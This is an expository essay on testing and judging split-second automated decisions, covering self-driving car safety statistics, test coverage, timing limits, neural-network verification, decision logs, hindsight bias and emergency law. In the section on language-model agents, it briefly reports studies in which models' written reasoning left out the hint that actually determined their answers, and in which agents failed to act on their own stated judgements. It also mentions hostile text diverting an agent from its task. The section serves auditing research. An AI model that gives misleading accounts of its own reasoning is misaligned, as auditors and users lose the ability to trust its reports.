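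Any judgement of Patriot's fast protocol should also consider its successes. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower protocol might have saved the three airmen whom Patriot killed, but it might also have let a missile through. We cannot tell from the friendly-fire cases alone which risk was greater.

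A good overall safety record can also hide poor decisions in emergencies. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about the service as a whole, but it doesn't show how well the cars decide in an emergency. Suppose human drivers get into 100 emergencies over some distance and ten end in injury. If driverless cars get into only nine over the same distance, and a fifth of those end in injury, they average 1.8 injuries, which is 82 percent fewer even though each emergency is twice as likely to hurt someone. Much of Waymo's record could come from patient driving that avoids emergencies.

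The figure also leaves out mistakes that hurt nobody. Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries, so even a later version of the analysis would not count them. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian. In all those miles, apparently no one had been trapped under a car when it followed the rule that sent the taxi to the side of the road.

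## How can a fast decision procedure be tested?

A car may follow a faulty emergency rule for years before the fault hurts anyone, because emergencies are rare. Testers who count only injuries will therefore find the fault late. An auditor, meaning someone who examines the system independently of the team that built it, can look for it earlier by checking how the car decided. In each recorded or simulated emergency, there are four things to check:

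- whether the software followed its specification
- whether the brakes or steering took effect before the deadline
- whether the options it generated included a reasonable one
- whether it used its fallback action when it should have, and only then

For the third check, the auditor can give the same inputs to a slow planner that has hours to search. If the slow planner finds a much better path than any on the fast planner's list, the list was poor, even if the car chose correctly from it. For the fourth, a tester can cause a failure on purpose. In the Simplex example, the monitor had to switch to plain braking when the obstacle was 20.6 m away, so a tester can crash the planner at 25 m and measure where the switch happens.

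Suppose a car collides in 15 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, and in another 40 it brakes too late but the obstacle moves out of the way. An auditor who checks whether the car met its deadlines finds those 40 as well as the collisions.

### Miles without a death

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the probability that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

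*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths. If self-driving cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

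Fleets are now much larger. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, points out that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo alone had passed 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. With no deaths, that distance would put the upper bound on the death rate at 1.11 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate in 2013. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in one of the others. The human rate counts every death, whoever caused the crash, so this one should count too. Over n miles, one death raises the bound from 3/n to 4.74/n, and two raise it to 6.30/n. A fleet with two deaths would therefore need 578 million miles to reach the same bound as a fleet with none after 275 million.

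The comparison is also rough because the human rate covers all American roads, while Waymo chooses where its cars drive. The company has also changed its software many times, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Injury rates can be tested with far fewer miles. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that a system matches that rate.

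But most of those miles contain no emergency. If a car uses its emergency procedure once in 100,000 miles, 270 million miles include 2,700 uses, and a perfect record would show only that the procedure fails less than about once in 900 uses. If there are 20 equally common kinds of emergency, each has occurred 135 times, and the record would show only that the procedure fails less than about once in 45 uses for each kind.

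Testers need fewer miles if they count missed deadlines as well as deaths. Estimating the rate of any kind of failure to within 20 percent takes 96 failures of that kind. If a car brakes late once in a million miles, testers can estimate its rate of late braking from 96 million miles. To turn that into a death rate, they also have to learn from crash data or simulation how often late braking kills someone.

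### Scenarios and coverage

Testers can also stage emergencies, in simulation or on a track, instead of waiting for them. UN Regulation 185, the pending rules for approving driverless vehicles, relies heavily on such scenarios. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main paragraphs, which require a manufacturer to explain how it finds and generates normal, critical and failure situations, including ones in which the car has to start a fallback. The manufacturer must also state how it measures *coverage* (how fully the tests represent the conditions the car will meet) and what target it set. Assessors then consider simulation, track and road tests together. Mileage alone won't satisfy these requirements, but Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in claiming that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, since the paragraphs it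 quotes include real-world testing.

The quoted paragraphs call for "reasonable" coverage but let the manufacturer choose how to measure it, and the manufacturer could choose an easy measure. Suppose testers describe traffic with ten factors, such as lighting, road surface and type of road user, and give each factor five values, which makes 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Many faults need only two particular values to coincide, and there are 1,125 pairs of values. Fewer than 50 well-chosen tests can include every pair, so the manufacturer can report 100 percent coverage of pairs. But there are 15,000 triples, and each test contains only 120 of them, so 50 tests include at most 40 percent. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, away from a crossing, in the dark, and a set of tests could include every pair of those conditions without ever combining all three.

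The percentage also depends on the list of factors. If nobody listed pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, the tests can meet every target without including one of these pedestrians. SAE proposed in April 2026 that assessors should be able to identify situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. This would help because the assessor may think of a situation the manufacturer missed, though both may miss the same one.

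### Can the software miss its deadline?

A planner that usually finishes in time may still be late in an emergency. Engineers use *worst-case timing analysis* to find an upper limit on how long a program can take on its hardware. They can time many runs and add a margin, but the slowest case may not be among those runs. Alternatively, they can analyse the program itself by working out how often each loop can repeat, modelling how long the processor takes over each instruction, and adding up the times along the longest path. The resulting limit is safe if the model of the processor is right, though it is often longer than any run that will occur.

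The table applies both methods to the car that has 0.93 s before it must brake. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Average | Longest in a million runs | Limit from analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the obstacle | 0.10 s | 0.18 s | 0.25 s |
| Choose an action | 0.25 s | 0.45 s | 0.60 s |
| Brakes respond | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 0.55 s | 0.83 s | 1.05 s |

The car meets its deadline even if every stage takes as long as its slowest measured run, but the analysis does not rule out a total of 1.05 s. The engineers can address this without a faster planner by adding a timer that stops the planner after 0.48 s. The car then uses the planner's best answer so far, or brakes if there is none. The total is then at most 0.93 s, and the engineers only have to prove that the timer and the fallback work.

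Programs that share a processor also delay one another. Suppose the planner needs 0.30 s of processing, and a more urgent sensor program interrupts it for 0.02 s in every 0.10 s. The longest time R from start to finish satisfies

R = 0.30 + 0.02 × ⌈R/0.10⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Putting R = 0.30 into the right-hand side gives 0.36, putting in 0.36 gives 0.38, and 0.38 gives 0.38 again. The planner can therefore take 0.38 s, about a quarter longer than it would alone.

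Many neural networks are easy to time because they perform the same operations for every input. A language model is much harder to time because the length of its reasoning varies. If it runs on a remote server, its response time also depends on the connection and on demand from other customers. The dependable way to limit the delay is again a timer outside the model, with a fallback that works without the model's answer.

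### Proofs about neural networks

Tests cover only a sample of situations, whereas *formal verification* proves mathematically that a program has some property in every situation within a stated range. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used it on the 45 neural networks that researchers had trained to replace the large table in ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. If we know which units are passing on their inputs, we can write the network as a simple linear formula, but 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

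Katz's program, Reluplex, avoided checking most of these patterns by leaving each unit undecided until the proof required a decision. For example, it proved that within certain ranges of distance and speed, the networks it checked never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For another property, it found an input on which a network gave the wrong advice.

Most leading programs now calculate limits on a network's output and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1 and whose output is

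max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.7. The first term is at most 1 and the second, which is subtracted, is at least 0, but this only shows that the output is at most 1. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 completes the proof. Below 0.5, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is always 0.5.

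*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well such methods performed in a competition. The winning program in the main track, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. One of the networks, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but the vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, had only two or three layers because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. The computer scientist Stanley Bak had an AI system write the code for Vibecheck, which came second.

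Many verification problems are still too hard. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 s for each of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify, and it ran out of time on 2,994. For one classifier it failed on 14 percent. Engineers run these proofs beforehand, so the car doesn't have to wait for them, but a manufacturer may need thousands after every software change.

Verification programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times, and Agate, an early prototype, 955 times. Ladner and colleagues want future entrants to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the chip that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold when the network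 runs.

Even a correct proof covers only the situations in its model. Many problems in the competition concern small changes to a particular image, such as changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness scale. Proving that such changes never switch the network's label for that image from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" doesn't show that the network will recognise the next pedestrian. The ACAS Xu problems cover part of the possible encounters. Another set covers every state of some small control systems, but each system has only two to six quantities, and the proofs rely on a model of how those quantities change. If a real intruder turns more sharply than the model allows, the aircraft can collide even though the proof is correct.

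### Safety cases and hazards nobody has listed

Judging whether the system is safe enough means combining the mileage, scenarios, timing limits and proofs. The UN rules for driverless vehicles require a safety case, which does this through claims, arguments and supporting evidence. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents once the vehicles are on the road, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

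One claim in such a safety case might be that a car travelling at 15 m/s stops for any obstacle it detects 30 m ahead. The argument is that the brakes take effect within 0.93 s and then slow the car at 7 m/s². The evidence is the timing analysis and a set of brake tests. If the tests took place on dry roads and a wet road allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 m to stop, so the brakes must take effect within 0.5 s. The claim is therefore false on wet roads, even though the evidence is correct. A good safety case lists the road surface as an assumption so that someone can check it.

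ISO 21448 and UL 4600 both deal with hazards like this. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, because the design is inadequate for the situation or people misuse the system. The older ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and directs developers to reduce both hazardous groups. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product must address. It contains long lists of hazards to consider and requires the company to track measurements that would show an assumption has failed. In the example, the company could record how often its cars brake at less than 7 m/s².

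Developers can't list the unknown hazards, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea, puts the chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before at roughly

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of events seen).

If a fleet has recorded 2,000 emergencies and 12 kinds have each occurred exactly once, the next emergency has about a 0.6 percent chance of being a kind the fleet has not recorded. Designers can use this as a starting figure for the catch-all entry in the car's list of outcomes. The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles past traffic, and it depends on how finely people divide emergencies into kinds. It does not measure how bad a new kind of emergency would be.

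The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe. An independent assessor can question such an assumption, but only if the contract and the schedule allow time.

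### What a decision record should hold

To check a decision afterwards, an auditor needs a record of how the system made it. Ordinary crash recorders provide very little of this information. They usually save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they can miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist (Chen and Hynd, 2025). Their report for the British government, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describes a newer recorder for automated driving, which would also cover emergency manoeuvres and fallbacks that end without a crash. The table compares the data described in the report with what an auditor would want to know about the braking car.

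| Item | Example entry | In the automated-driving recorder? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Obstacle at 30 m, speed 15 m/s | Partly, as data on the surroundings and the vehicle |
| Options considered | Brake, swerve left, swerve right | Not mentioned |
| Time used | 0.41 s of the 0.48 s allowed | Only the times of events |
| Reason for stopping | No better option expected | Not mentioned |
| Rule applied | "Hit nothing" outranked "stay on own side" | Not mentioned |
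| Fallback | Not needed | Yes |

The recorder is designed mainly to show whether the software or a person was in control and what the car then did. This helps settle who is liable, but it would often not show why the car swerved. An April 2026 proposal, *Correction to the DSSAD annex*, would require the recorder to save images from 7 s before a triggering event to 7 s after it. In the Uber crash, the images would have covered the whole 5.6 s in which the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, but would not alone have shown the classifications. In the Cruise crash, if the first impact was the only trigger, the images would have ended 1.8 s before the taxi finally stopped. GlobalAutoRegs lists changes to the recording requirements among the last amendments to Regulation 185 before its adoption in June.

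The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and requires their providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. For most systems, the act doesn't prescribe what each entry contains, so a provider could comply without recording which options the software rejected. The act also leaves type-approved cars largely to vehicle law. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses that the act lists and to August 2028 for others, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

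Simple rules need much shorter records. When the drone used take-the-best to choose between two fields, a complete explanation was that neither field had power lines and only field A was level. The planner that scored 500 paths by 20 rules could save the best few paths, their scores, and enough information to reproduce the rest.

### Running the decision again

An auditor who has the original inputs and the same version of the software can replay a decision and change one thing at a time. If the planner uses random numbers, the auditor also needs a record of those, because different random numbers could change the result.

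One useful test is to rerun the decision with more time. Suppose the car braked after 0.41 s, with an expected utility of −2, and the auditor gives it 10 s with the same inputs. If it still brakes, the deadline didn't affect the choice. If it finds a path worth −0.5, the deadline reduced expected utility by 1.5, and a faster planner might have recovered some of that. If the choice is plainly bad even with 10 s, the fault lies in the options, the forecasts or the values, and a faster processor won't correct it.

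The auditor can also change a single input. Replaying the Uber crash with Herzberg labelled as a pedestrian would show whether the label alone kept the car from braking. To test whether a car obeys a ban on weighing lives by age, the auditor can change a pedestrian's estimated age while keeping the person's size, position and speed the same. If the car's path changes, age affected the choice.

Such a change can create a situation that could never occur, such as a pedestrian moving at 20 m/s, and the result is then of little use. The recording is also insufficient once the replayed car takes a different path, because it contains only what other people did in response to the original one. A driver who stayed in her lane might have braked if the car had swerved. The auditor has to simulate her reaction, so the later part of the replay is only as reliable as the simulation.

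### Agents that write down their reasons

Foster argues that correctness has to mean something different for language-model agents because they generate their plans as they run. A tester can compare a conventional program's outputs with the specified ones, but has to judge an agent by how it behaves in pursuit of a goal. Foster's examples of failures include an agent using resources without limit and hostile text diverting an agent from its task. An auditor can test for both and check that an agent stays within its permissions.

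These agents often write out their reasoning, but this record of the decision may leave out what actually determined the choice. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Another Anthropic team examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model estimated the total and separately worked out the last digit, but when asked for its method, it described the standard one of carrying the one.

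*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* and Reblitz-Richardson's tests showed that agents also sometimes fail to act on what they write. An auditor who read only the agents' judgements would have expected different actions.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping, because it sometimes reveals a plan to break a rule and helps auditors choose what to test. If an agent writes that it chose a supplier for its low price, the auditor can raise the price and run the decision again. If the agent chooses the same supplier at double the price, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Chen's team used the same method, adding a hint to a question and leaving the rest unchanged.

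An auditor needs to replay a scenario more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Even if an agent never breaks a rule in 60 repetitions, the 3/n bound allows a failure rate of up to 5 percent in that scenario. The auditor also needs the exact version of the model, the full prompt and the results of every tool the agent called. Companies regularly replace the models they host, and once a version is gone, an auditor can read the reasons it gave but can't test them.

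## How should a split-second decision be judged afterwards?

An auditor who replays a decision can work out what the system knew and how long it had. Judges, juries and engineers usually hear the result first, which can distort their view of the decision. Suppose 1,000 cars face the earlier choice between braking, with an expected utility of −2, and swerving, with −10. If all brake, 50 have a minor collision. If all swerve, 100 have a serious collision and 900 get away safely. Someone who judged each car by its result would condemn 50 good decisions in the first case and approve 900 bad ones in the second.

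### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the rater has all the information the decision-maker had. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 percent of patients. The students knew these odds, so the outcome gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. Yet their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Over seven matched pairs of cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70.

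Each student rated both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues showed 692 people one version each of the heart case in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between the good and bad outcomes. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

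When nobody knows how a system made a decision, the outcome is useful evidence of whether it decided well. Suppose a car with a sound planner collides in 5 percent of emergencies and a car with a faulty one collides in 20 percent, and an investigator thinks a car is equally likely to have either. After one collision, the probability that the planner is faulty rises from 50 to 80 percent. After one safe escape, it falls only to 46 percent. But if the investigator examines the planner and finds it sound, the collision is no longer a reason to doubt it.

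*Hindsight bias* leads people who know what happened to overestimate how likely it was beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them, often falsely, that one of the outcomes had happened. Participants who were not told a result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 such comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

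In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result. The gap was still 9.2 points. Knowing the result also changed which facts people thought important. People who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers had learned caution after defeats 5.8 out of 7 for importance, compared with 4.3 among people who did not know the result.

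Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found the effect again with 890 people in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021). Seda and colleagues, in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a pooled effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. Studies using other designs give more support. In 2004 Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39. The bias therefore seems real but smaller and less dependable than Fischhoff's results suggest, whereas outcome bias replicated well in the larger test.

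### Moral luck

Suppose two drivers neglect their brakes in the same way. A child runs in front of one driver, who cannot stop and kills the child. The other gets home safely. Most people blame the first driver more, although both drivers controlled the same things. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed cases like this in a 1976 symposium and called the problem *moral luck*. The problem is a conflict between two common convictions, that people are to blame only for what they control and that killing a child is worse than getting home safely.

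One solution is to separate blame from what a person owes. The two drivers were equally careless, but only the first must answer to a victim's family and compensate them. This seems right, and it explains why a driver who was not careless may still feel bound to do something for the family of someone he hit. Baron and Hershey add a practical reason for punishing people by results. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and serious harm is some evidence of negligence. That reason is weaker for a machine that records its decisions.

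Luck is also less of an excuse for the designers of a fleet. If bad brakes give a driver a one-in-a-million chance of hurting somebody on each trip, and he makes 1,000 trips a year, he will probably never hurt anyone. A fleet with the same fault that makes 10 million trips a year will injure ten people a year on average, and has less than one chance in 20,000 of injuring nobody in that year. Its designers can therefore be almost certain that somebody will be hurt, even though they can't know who or when.

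### How the law treats people in emergencies

In negligence cases, which concern harm caused by carelessness, many American courts apply a *sudden-emergency doctrine*. Under North Carolina's jury instruction (UNC School of Government, *Negligence Issue*, 2022), a person suddenly faced with danger need not show the judgement expected of someone with more time. They need only make a choice that a reasonable and prudent person might have made in the same emergency, even if another choice looks better in hindsight.

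The doctrine does not cover people whose own negligence helped cause the emergency. Suppose a driver follows another car at 20 m/s with a gap of 10 m, and the car ahead brakes hard. He has half a second before he reaches the place where it began to brake. Even if he reacts as well as anyone could, the doctrine does not excuse his choice to follow so closely. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law quoted in Dog Bite Law's *Sudden Emergency Doctrine*, people are likewise liable for wrongful conduct that produced an emergency, even if they acted reasonably once it had begun. The hazard must also be sudden. North Carolina's courts have refused a jury instruction on the doctrine to a driver who lost control on a road that had been wet all along.

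In *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013, FindLaw), Colorado's supreme court told trial judges to stop giving this instruction because its "potential to mislead the jury greatly outweighs its minimal utility". Juries there can still consider an emergency, because the ordinary test is what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances.

American courts make a similar allowance for police officers. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), reproduced by FindLaw, officers had injured a diabetic man after mistaking his low blood sugar for drunkenness. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". *The "No 20/20 Hindsight" Rule*, a federal training guide from FLETC, quotes the Court's observation that officers often have to make "split-second judgments" in tense and uncertain circumstances.

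That left open how far back judges should look. In 2016 an officer near Houston, Roberto Felix, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill and two seconds later fired the first of two shots, killing him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix because he could reasonably have feared for his life. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule. The justices held that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events may make an ambiguous movement look either threatening or innocent. They did not decide whether courts should count it against an officer if he helped create the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car.

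Considering the whole encounter doesn't necessarily change the verdict. In September 2025, the Fifth Circuit's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) considered the entire traffic stop and ruled for Felix again, partly because Barnes had tried to flee. The family's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, which they say allows deadly force against any detained person who poses a "risk of flight".

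### Should machines get the same allowance?

A car's software also has little time and incomplete information. If a child steps out from behind a van 5 m ahead, the software could not have responded to her a second earlier unless a sensor could have detected her then. If no sensor could have, faulting the software for not responding sooner would be outcome bias. It could also lead to worse designs, because a company that expects blame for every injury has a reason to choose rules that are easy to defend after a crash over rules that lead to fewer injuries.

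On the other hand, the law makes allowances for people because they have to decide in the emergency itself, whereas a car in an emergency mostly applies rules that its designers had months to choose and test. If its planner needs 0.6 s and the specification leaves it 0.43 s, the designers could have found this out by timing the planner during those months.

This objection is strong, and the fairest response is to judge the software's decision and its designers' decisions separately, each by the time and information available for it. An investigator would first ask whether the software did as well as it could with its rules, its sensors and the seconds it had, and then whether a competent team would have chosen those rules, sensors and speeds. Designers deserve allowance for hazards that a thorough search would have missed, but not for haste. They deserve more allowance for a plan that a language-model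 agent devised itself, though not for the permissions they gave it.

Lawsuits are likely to focus on the second question. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms* predicts that injured people will sue manufacturers over defective products rather than drivers for negligence. To prove a design defect, plaintiffs would have to show that the company failed to weigh the alternatives properly. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, compared such claims with earlier vehicle cases and concluded that manufacturers are right to worry about them. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, uses legal principles for emergencies as a guide to how cars should be programmed for unavoidable accidents.

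Hindsight bias can affect judgements of a design as much as judgements of a driver. After a crash, a hazard that the designers never listed may look obvious. A review panel could reduce this bias by asking outside engineers to rank 50 possible hazards without telling them which one caused the crash. If most of them rank that hazard near the top, the designers should have dealt with it, but if hardly any do, the omission was probably excusable.

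### Three yardsticks for one crash

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. The Robot Report reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and that Waymo said her injuries were minor.

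Waymo judged the car against a model of an always-attentive human driver, who it calculated would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School*, 2026). Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 6 mph has about 82 percent less energy than one at 14 mph. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the whole difference in speed comes from starting to brake 0.3 s earlier.

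This comparison is demanding in one respect, because real drivers are often distracted, but it takes the approach speed as given. Under its other assumptions, a car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. By starting its comparison when the child appeared, Waymo made much the same mistake as the courts that considered only Felix's last two seconds. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also cautions that the comparison is "not that simple". The US safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

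Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a broader standard, requiring self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as the legal benchmark for people too. In June 2026, the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out the government's draft principles for applying the standard. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* describes five themes in the draft, including anticipating hazards as well as reacting to them. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

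The driver performance models in UN Regulation 157 are more precise. In one of them, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognise a risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. At 17 mph the car covers 8.7 m in that time, so if the child had appeared any closer, the model driver would have hit her without slowing. The model was built for other vehicles cutting in or braking on motorways, so applying it to a school street is only an illustration.

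| Yardstick | When the comparison starts | Question about the Santa Monica crash |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent driver | On the approach to the school | Would such a driver have passed the parked cars more slowly? |
| UN performance model | When the risk becomes visible | Could a driver with these reaction times have avoided the child? |
| Waymo's attentive driver | When the child begins to emerge | Would this driver have hit her harder? |

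The British standard is the best of the three for this crash, because a careful driver slows down near a school before there is any emergency. But it is vague, so two assessors could disagree about whether 17 mph was too fast, whereas everyone who applies a model with fixed reaction times gets the same answer. A regulator could use the British standard to set the approach speed and the model to test the reaction.

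None of these standards settles whether a machine should do better than a good human driver. If a car's sensors could detect children's feet beneath a parked SUV, the fact that a human driver could not have seen them seems a poor excuse.

### Who answers for the decision?

Soh (2020) argues that liability for automated vehicles should depend on control, meaning influence over risks rather than physical steering. On this view, manufacturers, software developers, fleet operators and sometimes consumers still control a driverless car. In Santa Monica, the developers determined how fast the car would pass parked vehicles, and the fleet operator could decide whether to send cars past a school when children were arriving. Waymo was both developer and operator, and nobody was in the car to supervise it. When the developer and operator are different companies, each can blame the other, but an investigator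 can ask what each could have changed, how easily, and what it knew at the time.

An injured person can be compensated before anyone decides who was at fault. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. This separates blame from what the injured person is owed, since they need medical care whether or not the car was well designed.

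Human supervisors are the hardest to judge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls them *moral crumple zones* because they can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the company, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors did not charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The software had sounded its alert 0.2 s before impact, which was too late for anyone to respond if a person needs about 2 s to look up, understand the scene and brake.

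She did have some control, however, since she could have been watching the road. The objection is stronger when a supervisor does watch but the system gives no sign of trouble until it is too late. Even in her case, the company had designed a job that required hours of attention to a car that seldom needed help. Attention predictably lapses in such work, and the company had far more time than she did to address that.

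A supervisor should therefore answer for failing to intervene only if a competent person in the same position would have had time to notice the problem and act. Britain's 2024 act partly follows this principle. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and an authorised company answers for it instead. If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity normally lasts until a set period has passed. If that period is too short, the blame falls on someone who does not yet have real control. Ten seconds may be enough for a person who is awake and facing forward to take over on a clear motorway, but not for one who has to work out why the car stopped driving itself.
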